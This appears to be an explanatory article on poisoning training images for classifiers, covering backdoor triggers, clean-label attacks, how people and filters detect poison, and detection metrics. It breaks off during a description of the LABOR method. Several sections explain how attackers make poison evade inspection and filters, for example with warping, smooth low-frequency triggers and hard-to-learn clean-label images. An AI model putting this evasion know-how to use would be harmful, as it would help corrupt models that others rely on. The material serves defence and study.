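# Detecting Poisoned Training Images by Eye and by Automated Filter, and How Feature-Space Attacks Try to Evade Detection

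## What poisoned training images are and how detection is scored

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Most of this literature studies image classifiers, which learn from a large collection of pictures, each labeled with its class ("stop sign", "frog"). Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels, so anyone who can add pictures to the collection can influence the finished model. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker can get pictures into a collection just by leaving them on the web for a data-collection bot to pick up.

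A poisoned image is a training image that someone has altered, mislabelled or both, so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three aims. The crudest is to lower the model's overall accuracy, which ordinary monitoring usually exposes, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). The other two are to plant a hidden rule in the model (a backdoor) and to get one particular test image misclassified. Both leave overall accuracy nearly intact, which is why the training images themselves are inspected.

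### A backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier

In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and labeled these pictures "speed limit".

A network can recognize an ordinary stop sign by its shape and lettering. The added pictures show the same shape and lettering but are labeled "speed limit". The yellow square distinguishes them from ordinary stop signs, so a network trained to reduce its error on all the pictures learns an extra rule that a yellow square means a speed limit. This rule is the backdoor, the square is its trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class.

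The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Testing on clean held-out pictures does not reveal the rule, because none of them contains the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about backdoors in general. The average accuracy in this experiment makes the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was, because accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. Someone who could compare each class's accuracy with that of an unpoisoned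 network might have become suspicious, but most users have no such network.

In the *BadNets* scenario, the attacker also runs the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) instead considers an attacker who can only add images and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. About 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

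That is one image in 12,000, or a poison rate of roughly 0.008%. The poison rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of images in either the whole training set or one class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides by the whole training set, as is usual. In a set of 10,000 images with 1,000 under each of ten labels, 100 poisoned images that all carry the same label make up 1% of the set but 10% of that class. The 10% rate is the relevant one for a filter that works through the data class by class.

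### Label, image, or both

For detection, the useful way to sort poisoned images is by what the attacker changed. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses three groups, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same three under other names.

- Label only. The picture is untouched and its label is wrong, for example an ordinary photograph of a cat filed under "dog".
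- Image only. The label is right as far as any human can tell, and the attacker has altered the pixels, often too faintly to notice.
- Both. The picture carries a trigger and its label is wrong, as with the stop signs above.

Papers call an image-only poison clean-label and the other two kinds dirty-label. (Zeng and colleagues write "feature-only" for image-only. By "feature" they mean the content of the picture there, which is not the sense the word has in the rest of this literature.)

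Dirty-label poisoning is the more direct way to teach a false rule, but it leaves a visible mismatch between image and label. Gao and colleagues observe that making the trigger invisible does not remove the mismatch. A stop sign with an undetectable mark and the label "speed limit" is still mislabelled. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem, but NIST reports that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned images to work. Clean-label poisoning suits the common situation in which an attacker can supply images but someone else assigns the labels.

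Knowing whether an attacker changed images or labels is not enough to identify the attacker's goal. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* mentions a method, FLIP, that plants a backdoor using only wrong labels, and an attacker who changes only images can be planting a backdoor or attacking a single picture.

A backdoor works on any number of future images, provided the attacker can add the trigger to them. Targeted poisoning attacks one chosen test image and needs no trigger. For example, the attacker picks one photograph of one person, and the trained model misclassifies that photograph unaltered. A curator may therefore have no repeated mark to search for and very few poisoned images to find. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded with a single poisoned image in a favourable setting, where only the network's last layer was trained, and accuracy on the other test images fell by 0.2% on average.

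### Images as positions in a feature space

Cinà and colleagues describe an image model as two parts in sequence. The first, the feature extractor, turns an image into a list of numbers, and the second uses that list to assign the image a class. The numbers can be treated as coordinates that give each image a position in feature space (also called "latent space" or "representation space"). A real extractor produces hundreds or thousands of numbers per image, but two are enough to show the idea.

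If the first number is high for octagonal outlines and the second is high for printed digits, an ordinary stop sign might have features (9, 1) and an ordinary speed-limit sign (1, 9). A second photograph of the same stop sign, taken from one step to the left, would differ from the first at almost every pixel because every edge has moved. But its features might be (8.8, 1.1), a distance of only about 0.2 from those of the first photograph.

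Images that look the same can also have very different features. An attacker can change a copy of the first photograph, too faintly for a person to see, so that its features come out at (2, 8). The copy's features are then 9.9 away from the original's and only 1.4 away from the speed-limit sign's, but a person would still call it a stop sign without hesitating. Shafahi and colleagues made real images of this type, using pictures of dogs whose features nearly matched those of a fish.

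An image's position in feature space depends on the network as well as the image. A different feature extractor gives the same image a different position, and further training can change it again. In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a network on data that included a poisoned image, and the early layers changed so that the image moved back among those of its labeled class. A claim that a poisoned image "looks normal in feature space" therefore means little without knowing which model supplied the features and whether that model had trained on the poison.

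### Unusual to a person, unusual to a model

A poisoned image can stand out visually or in feature space. A person compares the picture with its label and looks for odd marks. A feature-based filter compares the image's position in feature space with those of other images under the same label and gives it an outlier score, which measures how unusual it is among them.

The poisoned images in *BadNets* are vulnerable to detection both by eye and by automated filter. A person can see that they are stop signs with the wrong label and a yellow square. Inside one of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, and a filter could measure this activity. Latent separation means that poisoned and clean images of one class form separate groups like this in the features of a model trained on both.

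An automated filter can catch a poisoned image that a human reviewer misses, and vice versa. A reviewer would miss the faintly altered stop sign at (2, 8), but it lies far from the other stop signs, so a filter using that extractor could flag it. An image whose features blend in perfectly might still have a sticker on it that any reviewer would notice. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poison with wrong labels but close to chance when only the pixels had changed. Most of the automated methods they tried did better than people in the second case.

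*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored images without any assumptions is an ill-defined task. A network may learn from its training data that red vehicles tend to be fire engines and that signs with yellow squares are speed limits, and the data alone doesn't show that the second pattern was planted. Every filter therefore has to assume something about the trace an attack leaves. One such assumption is latent separation, which means that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters in the model's feature space. This holds for a broad range of attacks, but inspecting the model's features is not a reliable backstop, because an attacker who knows that a defender relies on latent separation can design an attack that breaks it.

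### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

In a made-up example to illustrate the measures of detection, a filter flags 575 images from the earlier set of 10,000, which contains 100 poisoned images.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of poisoned images that the filter flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that the filter flags by mistake, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

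A detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. A filter that flags every image detects 100% of the poisoned images, and one that flags half the images at random detects about 50%.

Precision behaves differently from the other rates because it depends on how much poison there is. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and poison rate *p* (as a share of the images screened),

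precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the number of poisoned images falls from 100 to 10, the same filter catches 8 of them and still flags about 500 clean images, so precision drops to 1.6%. On an entirely clean set, it flags about 500 images, all wrongly. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, lists behaviour on clean data among the things that papers report too seldom.

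Attack success rate measures the trained model, not the filter. Suppose the curator deletes the 575 flagged images and trains on the other 9,425. A researcher who knows the trigger then adds it to 500 test images from the nine other classes, and the model puts 400 of them in the target class. The attack success rate is 80%, even though the filter caught four in five poisoned images. These figures are invented, but such a result is plausible. The 20 poisoned images the filter missed make up 0.2% of the remaining data, about 25 times the poison rate that was enough for Chen and colleagues, though their dataset was far larger, so comparing the rates alone proves little.

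Papers define these measures differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zeng and colleagues compute attack success only on test images from outside the target class. Abbasi and colleagues compute it on the whole test set, so with ten equal classes a model with no backdoor would score around 10% for correctly recognising the target class. Zeng and colleagues also use "precision" for the purity of the images a method selects as clean. By that definition, the filter in the table above would have a precision of 99.8% (9,405 out of 9,425), even though only 14% of the images it flags are poisoned.

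Published scores also come mostly from easier cases. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of the defences had been tested only against dirty-label attacks, mostly with simple visible patches, and that over 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. When they reran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

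### What the curator has and the user lacks

Only someone who planted the poison can fill in all four cells of that table. A curator with a real collection knows only the totals in the bottom row, 575 images flagged and 9,425 not flagged.

Still, the curator is in a strong position. Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the training data, a separate set of clean images, control over training, and the model's internal weights. A curator has the training data by definition and can usually train a model on it to obtain features and outlier scores. Many filters also need a trusted set, a small group of images believed clean, to establish what normal images look like, but the curator may have no obvious place to get one if the whole collection came from the open web.

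A user who downloads a trained model may have the weights but not the training images, and so cannot screen those images by eye or by filter. That user can still examine the network for signs of a backdoor, try to reconstruct a trigger, or check incoming images. A user who can only send queries to someone else's model has even less access. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed apply after training, when the attack may already have succeeded, and few act only before training.

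The curator's advantage applies only to attacks made through the training data. An attacker can also tamper with a model's weights directly, and Abbasi and colleagues note that this may leave no clear signature in the training images. A curator who uses a pretrained feature extractor from an untrusted source also faces this risk, even if the training images are clean.

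## Inspecting images by eye

A curator who has the training images can start by looking at them. This requires no trained model or trusted set, and the curator can spot a stop sign labeled "speed limit" without knowing anything about the attack. How much the curator catches depends mostly on what the attacker changed.

### Labels, patches, overlays and warps

An inspector checks whether the label fits the picture, which can expose dirty-label poison but not clean-label poison. The check depends on how well the inspector knows the classes. Anyone can tell a frog from a truck, but the face-recognition set that Chen and colleagues poisoned contained 1,283 people. An inspector who knows none of them can only compare each photograph with the others under the same name.

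The inspector also looks for things that don't belong in the picture. The easiest to see is a patch, such as the yellow square in the traffic-sign example. But a patch can also be an ordinary object. Chen and colleagues used glasses as triggers, and a face wearing glasses isn't suspicious. An inspector might detect the attack by noticing the same purple sunglasses on several different people labeled with one name, but only when viewing the images in a class together.

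An overlay is a second picture blended faintly across the whole image. Chen and colleagues compared two overlays, a Hello Kitty cartoon and a pattern of random pixels. At equal strength, the cartoon was visible as a watermark, while they judged the random pattern hard to notice, presumably because it looks like ordinary image noise. But the cartoon worked as a trigger at a much lower strength, so it isn't clear which would be easier for an inspector to spot in a real attack.

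The trigger in the training images can also be much fainter than the one the attacker uses later. In one version of the attack, Chen and colleagues blended barely visible glasses into the training images, then fooled the trained model with fully visible ones. An inspector who has seen the trigger in use may therefore look for something too obvious. Some faint triggers required more poisoned images. The attack needed about ten times as many with thin black frames as with purple sunglasses, which cover more of the face.

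Other attackers have used stripes and fake reflections. All of these add something to the image. Warping instead shifts the existing pixels slightly, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, argue that people are good at noticing an incongruous part of an image but bad at noticing small geometric distortions. Warping can still leave visible traces. Of the two warped traffic signs that their test participants caught most often, one was meant to be round but wasn't quite, and the other had a slightly curved right edge. Real signs can look like that, but few in that dataset did, so it helped to know what the other images looked like.

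### Magnification and difference images

Many research datasets consist of tiny pictures. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so an inspector has to enlarge it to examine it. Enlarging makes a small patch or a regular pattern easier to find, but it adds no detail to a blurred picture of something that might be a deer or a horse.

A difference image reveals more, but it requires the unaltered original. The inspector subtracts one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, and brightens the result. Identical pictures give solid black. A patch appears as a bright block, and an overlay appears as a faint copy of the picture the attacker blended in. A warp appears mainly as thin lines along edges, because shifting pixels within a plain area changes very little. Nguyen and Tran print magnified difference images for their own attack and several older ones.

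A curator may have the originals if the suspect images were copied from a public dataset that is available from a trusted source. Even then, harmless resizing or recompression also makes a copy differ from its original. For a photograph scraped from the web, the curator usually has no original to subtract.

Attack papers often measure how much poisoned images differ from the originals. *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) presents a clean-label attack on vision transformers, a type of neural network, and reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score that rises as two images become more similar. On CIFAR-10, its poisoned images scored about 41, while the visible-trigger attacks tested for comparison scored at most 24. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a score of 41 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.3 levels and a score of 24 to about 16.

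Such a score averages over the whole picture, so it can't show that a change is invisible. Only tests with people can show whether they notice it. If an attacker brightens a 3-by-3 square in a 32-by-32 image by 24 levels and changes nothing else, the score is also about 41, yet the square could be easy to see against a plain sky.

### Professional labellers and 16 poisoned datasets

Zeng and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to a curator's job. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each and poisoned 10% of each with a different attack. One attack changed only labels, five changed only images, and ten changed both. They poisoned the same positions in every dataset so that differences in the results would not come from some pictures being easier than others.

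Forty-eight people from three data-labelling companies inspected the images. Three inspectors worked on each dataset, and each inspector saw only one dataset, so they couldn't apply what they had learned from one attack to another. A web page displayed an image with its label, and the inspector decided whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Share of poisoned images missed |
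|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% |

The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned images in which the attacker had changed only the label. They did almost as well when the attacker had changed both the label and the image, as one would expect if they were relying mainly on the wrong label. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

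The miss rate of over 86% is close to what random guessing would produce. Someone who flags a tenth of the images at random will miss about 90% of the poison. The inspectors caught just under 14% of the image-only poison while flagging about 9% of clean images, so they had at best a slight ability to tell the two apart. Zeng and colleagues tested the traditional view that human inspection is the final defense against poisoning, and for image-only attacks this result is strong evidence against it.

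The exact numbers should be treated with caution, because the label-only figure comes from a single attack and three people. All the images came from CIFAR-10, and Zeng and colleagues say that the effects of image resolution and subject matter need further study. Larger images may not always help the inspector. They make clean images easier to recognise, which should reduce false alarms, but they also give an attacker many more pixels over which to spread a change.

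The poison rate was also far higher than many attacks require. An inspector who sees a wrong label every few minutes has a reason to stay alert, and this experiment did not measure how well inspectors do when they see only one in a whole day.

### Tests run by the designers of attacks

Most of the other evidence comes from people who had invented an attack and wanted to show that it was hard to see. Nguyen and Tran tested their warping attack and four older kinds of trigger. For each, they mixed 25 pictures from a German traffic-sign dataset with backdoored copies of the same pictures. They taught 40 people how the attacks work and what they look like, then asked them to judge whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers for each kind of trigger.

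| Trigger | Backdoored images passed as genuine | Genuine images called backdoored | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended overlay | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warping | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

Warping was clearly harder to spot than anything else in the test. It also made people doubt genuine pictures more often, because any slightly crooked sign looked suspicious.

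Participants in Nguyen and Tran's study did much better than guessing at telling warped pictures from genuine ones. They called 61.4% of the warped pictures backdoored but only 17.4% of the genuine ones, whereas random answers would give about the same rate for both. Nguyen and Tran nevertheless conclude that people can't detect the warped images, because the 38.6% that participants missed is not far from the 50% that random answers would give. Participants did have advantages that a curator lacks, since they were trained on the specific attack and their set contained both versions of every picture.

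In another respect the test was too hard, because participants judged only whether a picture looked genuine. In this attack the warped training images also carry the wrong label, so an inspector who saw the labels could catch them much more easily. The attack assumes that the attacker trains the model and delivers it finished, so no curator sees the training images at all. The 38.6% is best read as a measure of how visible the warp is, not as the share of these images that would get past a curator.

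Gong and colleagues tested a clean-label attack, in which poisoned images have correct labels, so inspectors can't spot them by their labels. They explained the attack to 50 volunteers aged 20 to 30 and used 80 poisoned images from four datasets. In one task, volunteers saw a clean image beside its poisoned version and rated the similarity from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("look exactly the same"). More than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9.

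In a second task, the volunteers saw the same kind of pair in shuffled order and had to pick the poisoned image. For about half of the images, fewer than 48% of the answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because the volunteers saw the original and the altered copy side by side, failure here is stronger evidence of invisibility than failure on single images. But the result doesn't show how they did on the other half. If they reliably recognised even a few of the 80 images, that would matter to a curator, who may need only one clear case to start investigating where a batch came from.

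The newest of these tests, from February 2026, also covers larger pictures. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied datasets that a curator has enlarged with an image generator. Their attack hides the trigger inside the generation process. They told 20 participants what triggers typically look like, then asked them to pick the one poisoned image in each group of five. The test used 200 groups for each of three datasets.

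Participants picked the wrong image 80.78% of the time on small CIFAR-10 images, 80.43% on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and 79.45% on pictures of cars. Random guesses would be wrong 80% of the time. If every participant judged all 200 groups, each figure rests on 4,000 answers, and chance would typically shift it by about 0.6 percentage points. The results are therefore what one would expect from random guessing.

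So the inspectors did poorly here even with larger images, but this result may not apply to altered photographs. Xiang and colleagues point out that generated images have flaws of their own, which make a trigger harder to recognise. For example, an inspector may not be able to tell whether the attack or the image generator caused a slightly warped car door.

Inspection can also constrain attackers without catching any of them, because making a trigger faint often weakens it. When Xiang and colleagues tuned six older attacks until the changes were invisible, the attacks' average success rates ranged from about 2% to 25%, compared with 72% for their own attack. However, they had an interest in the older attacks doing badly, and their datasets were small. The loss of effectiveness can also be modest. When Gong and colleagues gradually made part of their trigger fainter, its success rate on one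 dataset fell from 98% to 88%.

### Why fooling rates from different tests do not compare

Nguyen and Tran report a "fooling rate" (the share of answers that were wrong) of 38.6%, while Xiang and colleagues report 80%. Most of the gap comes from the design of the tests, so it isn't good evidence that the newer attack is about twice as good at fooling people.

| Test | What the participant judges | Result of pure guessing | Measured result |
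|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | One image with its label; one in ten is poisoned | 90% missed, if the person flags a tenth of the images | 10.8% missed (label and image changed); over 86% missed (image only) |
| Nguyen and Tran | One image without a label; half are backdoored | 50% wrong | 38.6% of warped images missed |
| Gong and colleagues | A poisoned image beside its original | 50% wrong | For about half of the images, under 48% of answers right |
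| Xiang and colleagues | Five images, exactly one poisoned | 80% wrong | 80.2% wrong on average |

Suppose a participant notices the alteration in 30% of poisoned images and guesses on the rest. If she judges images one at a time and guesses by flipping a coin, she passes half of the remaining 70% as genuine, for a fooling rate of 35%. If she has to pick the poisoned image out of five, four-fifths of her guesses are wrong and the fooling rate is 56%, even though she notices the alteration just as often.

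A fairer comparison measures how far each result is from guessing. For tests with single images, this is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for anyone who flags at random, however often they do it. The difference is 44 percentage points (61.4 minus 17.4) for warped traffic signs and about 85 for patched ones. For Zeng and colleagues' inspectors, it is about 80 points when both label and image had changed and under 5 when only the image had. These last two figures are approximate because they use the overall false-alarm rate. In the one-in-five test, the result is essentially the same as guessing.

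This correction doesn't remove the other differences. Some participants had been trained on the attack, and some could see the original image. Attack designers who ran tests also chose the rival attacks, how strongly to apply them, and which pictures to use. All of these researchers had some reason to prefer that people do badly, including Zeng and colleagues, who were proposing an automated method, since weak human performance helps the case for one. The image-only results still seem credible to me because three teams with quite different designs all got results near chance.

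### Vision-language models as inspectors

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and outputs a text answer, so a curator could give it the same questions as a human inspector. It can process far more images than a person can, without fatigue.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) directly compares human and automated inspection. The attack alters training images so that an image generator later adds a particular logo to its output unprompted. Human evaluators saw 25 poisoned and 25 original images in mixed order, one at a time, and the researchers gave the same instructions and questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. They then repeated the test with images that had the logo simply pasted in. This is a useful control because an inspector who misses a crudely pasted logo could not be expected to find a subtle one.

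However, the evaluation of the training pictures measured how natural they looked, and a picture of a coffee cup with a logo on it can look natural and still be poisoned. When the researchers later checked whether the generator's output contained the logo, they gave the evaluators a picture of the logo to look for, but a curator who doesn't yet know what the attacker planted would have no such picture.

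*From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses vision-language models to find triggers in face-recognition images. The individual verdicts often disagreed, and a number of pictures marked as originals received both "clean" and "poisoned" verdicts. The paper also combines verdicts by majority vote, which helps when the errors are scattered but not when all the models misclassify the same odd but harmless picture.

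Before relying on such a model, a curator should measure its detection and false-alarm rates on a set of images in which the poisoned ones are known, separately for wrong labels and altered pixels. A model that accurately recognizes a picture's content may well be good at detecting wrong labels, but that alone is no reason to expect it to detect changes that leave the content intact.

### How many of the flags are right

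A human inspector's precision drops when poison is rare, just as a filter's does. For attacks on both label and image, Zeng and colleagues found that inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images and flagged 9.13% of the clean ones. At those rates, an inspector checking 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, would correctly flag about 89 and wrongly flag about 82 of the 900 clean images. Just over half of the flags would be correct, which is quite workable.

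If the same 100 poisoned images were in a collection of 100,000, the inspector would still find about 89 of them, but would also wrongly flag 9.13% of the 99,900 clean images, or about 9,100. Only about 1% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

| Images | Poisoned | What the attacker changed | Correct flags | False flags | Precision of flags | Poisoned images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
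| 1,000 | 100 | Label and image | 89 | 82 | 52% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 100 | Label and image | 89 | about 9,100 | 1.0% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100 | Image only | 14 | 82 | 15% | 86 |
| 100,000 | 100 | Image only | 14 | about 9,100 | 0.2% | 86 |

The rows for image-only poison use a miss rate of 86%, so they slightly overstate how much poison the inspector catches. In the smaller image-only case, 10% of all images and 15% of the flagged images are poisoned. If the curator deletes every flagged image, 86 of the remaining 904 are still poisoned, so the poison rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

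The same exercise is worth doing when the labels are wrong. Deleting the flagged images in the first row lowers the poison rate from 10% to 1.3%, but it doesn't make the data safe. In the collection of 100,000, the 11 missed images make up about 0.012% of what remains, and Zeng and colleagues cite attacks of this kind that worked at a poison rate of 0.01%.

A second reviewer can reduce the number of false flags. Suppose another person rechecks all 9,200 or so flagged images in the second row, and the curator deletes only those that both people flag. If the two people's mistakes were unrelated, about 80 correct flags and 830 false ones would remain, and precision would rise from 1% to almost 9%. The real gain would be smaller, because their mistakes are probably related. For example, a blurry picture of a frog is likely to confuse both of them.

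Adding reviewers does not solve the problem of image-only poison. If three people each look at all 1,000 images and the curator deletes every image that any of them flags, then on the same assumption they catch about 36 of the 100 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 225 clean ones, so precision stays at around 14%.

Inspecting images by eye is also slow. At three seconds per image, one person needs 83 hours to go through 100,000 images once. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) assumes that nobody can inspect every image by hand and that the changes it studies are too faint to see. It proposes a small neural network that sorts images into poisoned and clean. Neither assumption comes from a test on people, but both fit the evidence above.

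One compromise is to have software rank the images and people review only the most suspicious ones. Suppose the ranking puts all 100 poisoned images among the top 1,000 out of 100,000. If their labels are wrong, the first row of the table applies. With image-only poison, the third row applies, and the reviewer would clear about 86 of the 100 poisoned images as harmless. Giving people the final say on such images can therefore undo most of the filter's work.

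## Checking images against a small trusted set

Software can use a trusted set of clean images to rank the rest of a collection by how badly each image fits with the trusted ones. A curator then reviews the images, starting with the worst fits.

### Ranking images by label probability

A classifier outputs a probability for every class, for example 90% for "frog", 5% for "cat" and a little for each of the others. If an image is labeled "truck" but the classifier gives "truck" a probability near zero, either the classifier or the label is probably wrong.

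In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then used it to check a whole training set that contained 100 *BadNets*-style poisoned images, which carry a trigger and usually a wrong label. For most of the poisoned images, the classifier gave the label a probability near zero. Among the 300 images with the lowest label probabilities, the researchers found more than 20 of the poisoned ones, and these looked clearly mislabelled.

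The training set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. A random 300 of them would contain 0.6 poisoned images on average, so the ranked list contained at least 33 times as many. A reviewer picking images at random would have to view about 10,000 to find 20. At three seconds per image, that would take more than eight hours, compared with 15 minutes for the ranked list.

The check still left almost 80 poisoned images in the set, so it is better for detecting that the data has been poisoned than for cleaning it. Turner and colleagues claim only that finding the 20 would probably lead to further inspection. Many clean images must have scored as low as the poisoned ones, as expected from a classifier trained on only about 100 examples of each class.

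Ranking also makes human review more precise. At the error rates that Zeng and colleagues measured for images with a changed label and changed pixels, a reviewer would recognise about 18 of the 20 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 26 of the 280 clean ones. About 41% of the flags would be right, compared with 2% if the same person went through all 50,000 images. The real figure would be lower than 41%, because images that confuse a classifier often confuse people too.

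### Clean-label poison as a response

Turner and colleagues ran this check to show that wrong labels expose an attack, and then designed clean-label backdoor poison to avoid the problem. But when they put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, it succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten target classes. A network can still recognise a truck with a trigger on it by its wheels and cab, so training gives the trigger little weight.

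They therefore also altered the poisoned images to make their ordinary content harder to learn from, which left the trigger as the easier clue. With the more effective of the two kinds of alteration, success rates rose substantially for almost every class once they had poisoned 1.5% of the class's images (75 in CIFAR-10).

The need for stealth limits this attack, because stronger alterations made it more effective but made the labels less plausible. The alterations also make images harder to classify, and such images tend to get a low label probability, which the check uses to rank them. Turner and colleagues concede that a filter may still flag their images as outliers. They claim only that a person who then looks at one won't find it clearly mislabelled. Ordinary datasets contain plenty of poor-quality pictures, so the reviewer will probably let it pass.

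The alternative is to delete the lowest-ranked images without review. Deleting 300 would discard only 0.6% of CIFAR-10. It is unclear how much clean-label poison this would remove, because the count of 20 comes from an attack that used wrong labels.

### Frequency patterns in the image itself

A filter can also ignore the label and examine only the pixels. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) builds such a filter with the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. The transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the picture, while high-frequency patterns change rapidly from one pixel to the next. Low frequencies dominate in photographs because sharp edges are scarce. On average, doubling a pattern's frequency reduces its strength to about a quarter.

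A row of eight pixels shows why this can expose a change that nobody would notice. Suppose a patch of sky has the brightness values 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 102, 103, 103. Adding and subtracting them in turn (100 − 100 + 101 − 101 and so on) gives 0, so there is no rapid alternation. An attacker then raises the odd-numbered pixels by 2 and lowers the even-numbered ones by 2. Each pixel has changed by only 2 levels out of 255, and the average brightness is the same, but the alternating sum is now 16. The highest-frequency part of the transform does roughly this over the whole picture.

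All eight kinds of trigger the researchers examined left strong high frequencies in the images, for different reasons. A patch has abrupt borders. An overlay mixes two unrelated pictures, so neighbouring pixels differ more than in either picture alone. Faint noise is a high-frequency pattern, and image generators leave such patterns when they enlarge small internal images into full-sized ones.

To build the detector, the researchers made altered copies of clean images using random blocks, noise, shadows and blended pictures. They then trained a network to distinguish the clean images from the altered ones by their frequencies. The training included none of the test triggers. For comparison, they trained a second detector on the raw pixels. The results on CIFAR-10 follow.

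| Trigger | Detected from frequencies | Detected from raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White square | 90.50% | 1.38% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.30% | 30.90% |
| Watermark | 99.99% | 72.19% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.99% | 56.46% |
| Changes to a few pixels | 100% | 0.00% |

The frequency detector caught an average of 98.5% of the backdoored images across three datasets. Its accuracy figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.3% on CIFAR-10, 1.4% on a set of celebrity faces and 12% on German traffic signs. If 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned, a detector with a 2.3% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,150 clean ones. At most 8% of its flags would be right, but there would still be far fewer flagged images to check than in the full training set.

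A detector trained on one dataset needs some trusted images from a new dataset before it is used there. The detector trained on CIFAR-10 caught at least 96% of the backdoored traffic signs for every trigger, but it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. After further training with 100 clean signs and altered copies of them, its false-alarm rate fell to about 17%, but its detection rate for the blended cartoon trigger also fell, from 96% to 46%.

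An attacker can also avoid high frequencies. Zeng, Park and colleagues designed a smooth trigger with a spectrum like that of a natural image, and its attack success rate was 97.25%. Ordinary patterns that they had only blurred averaged 75.54% and noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on clean images. After they added images with the smooth trigger to the detector's training, it classified 82.49% of a mixed set of clean and smooth-trigger images correctly and caught 89.37% of images with blurred triggers it had not trained on. When they instead trained it on a single blurred trigger, it recognised that trigger and missed the others. The 98.5% therefore applies to triggers whose designers were not trying to evade this kind of detector.

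### LABOR: grouping the images before naming them

People are good at recognising what a picture shows but poor at noticing faint changes to it. *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents LABOR, a four-step method that uses people only to recognise what images show and needs no trusted set.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the whole collection, including the labels. If there is a backdoor, the classifier learns it and puts the poisoned images in the target class.
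2. Sort the same images into groups by appearance, ignoring the labels, with as many groups as there are classes.
3. Have a person look at up to 20 images from each group and name the group after whatever most of them show.
4. Remove every image for which the group's name and the classifier's answer disagree.

A stop sign with a yellow square on it still looks mostly like a stop sign, so it falls into the stop-sign group, but the classifier labels it a speed-limit sign.

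Naming the groups takes little work. If a share *p* of a group belongs to one class, the probability that most of *n* randomly chosen images belong to it is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

With *p* = 80% and *n* = 15, this comes to 99.6%. For ten classes, someone has to look at 150 images.

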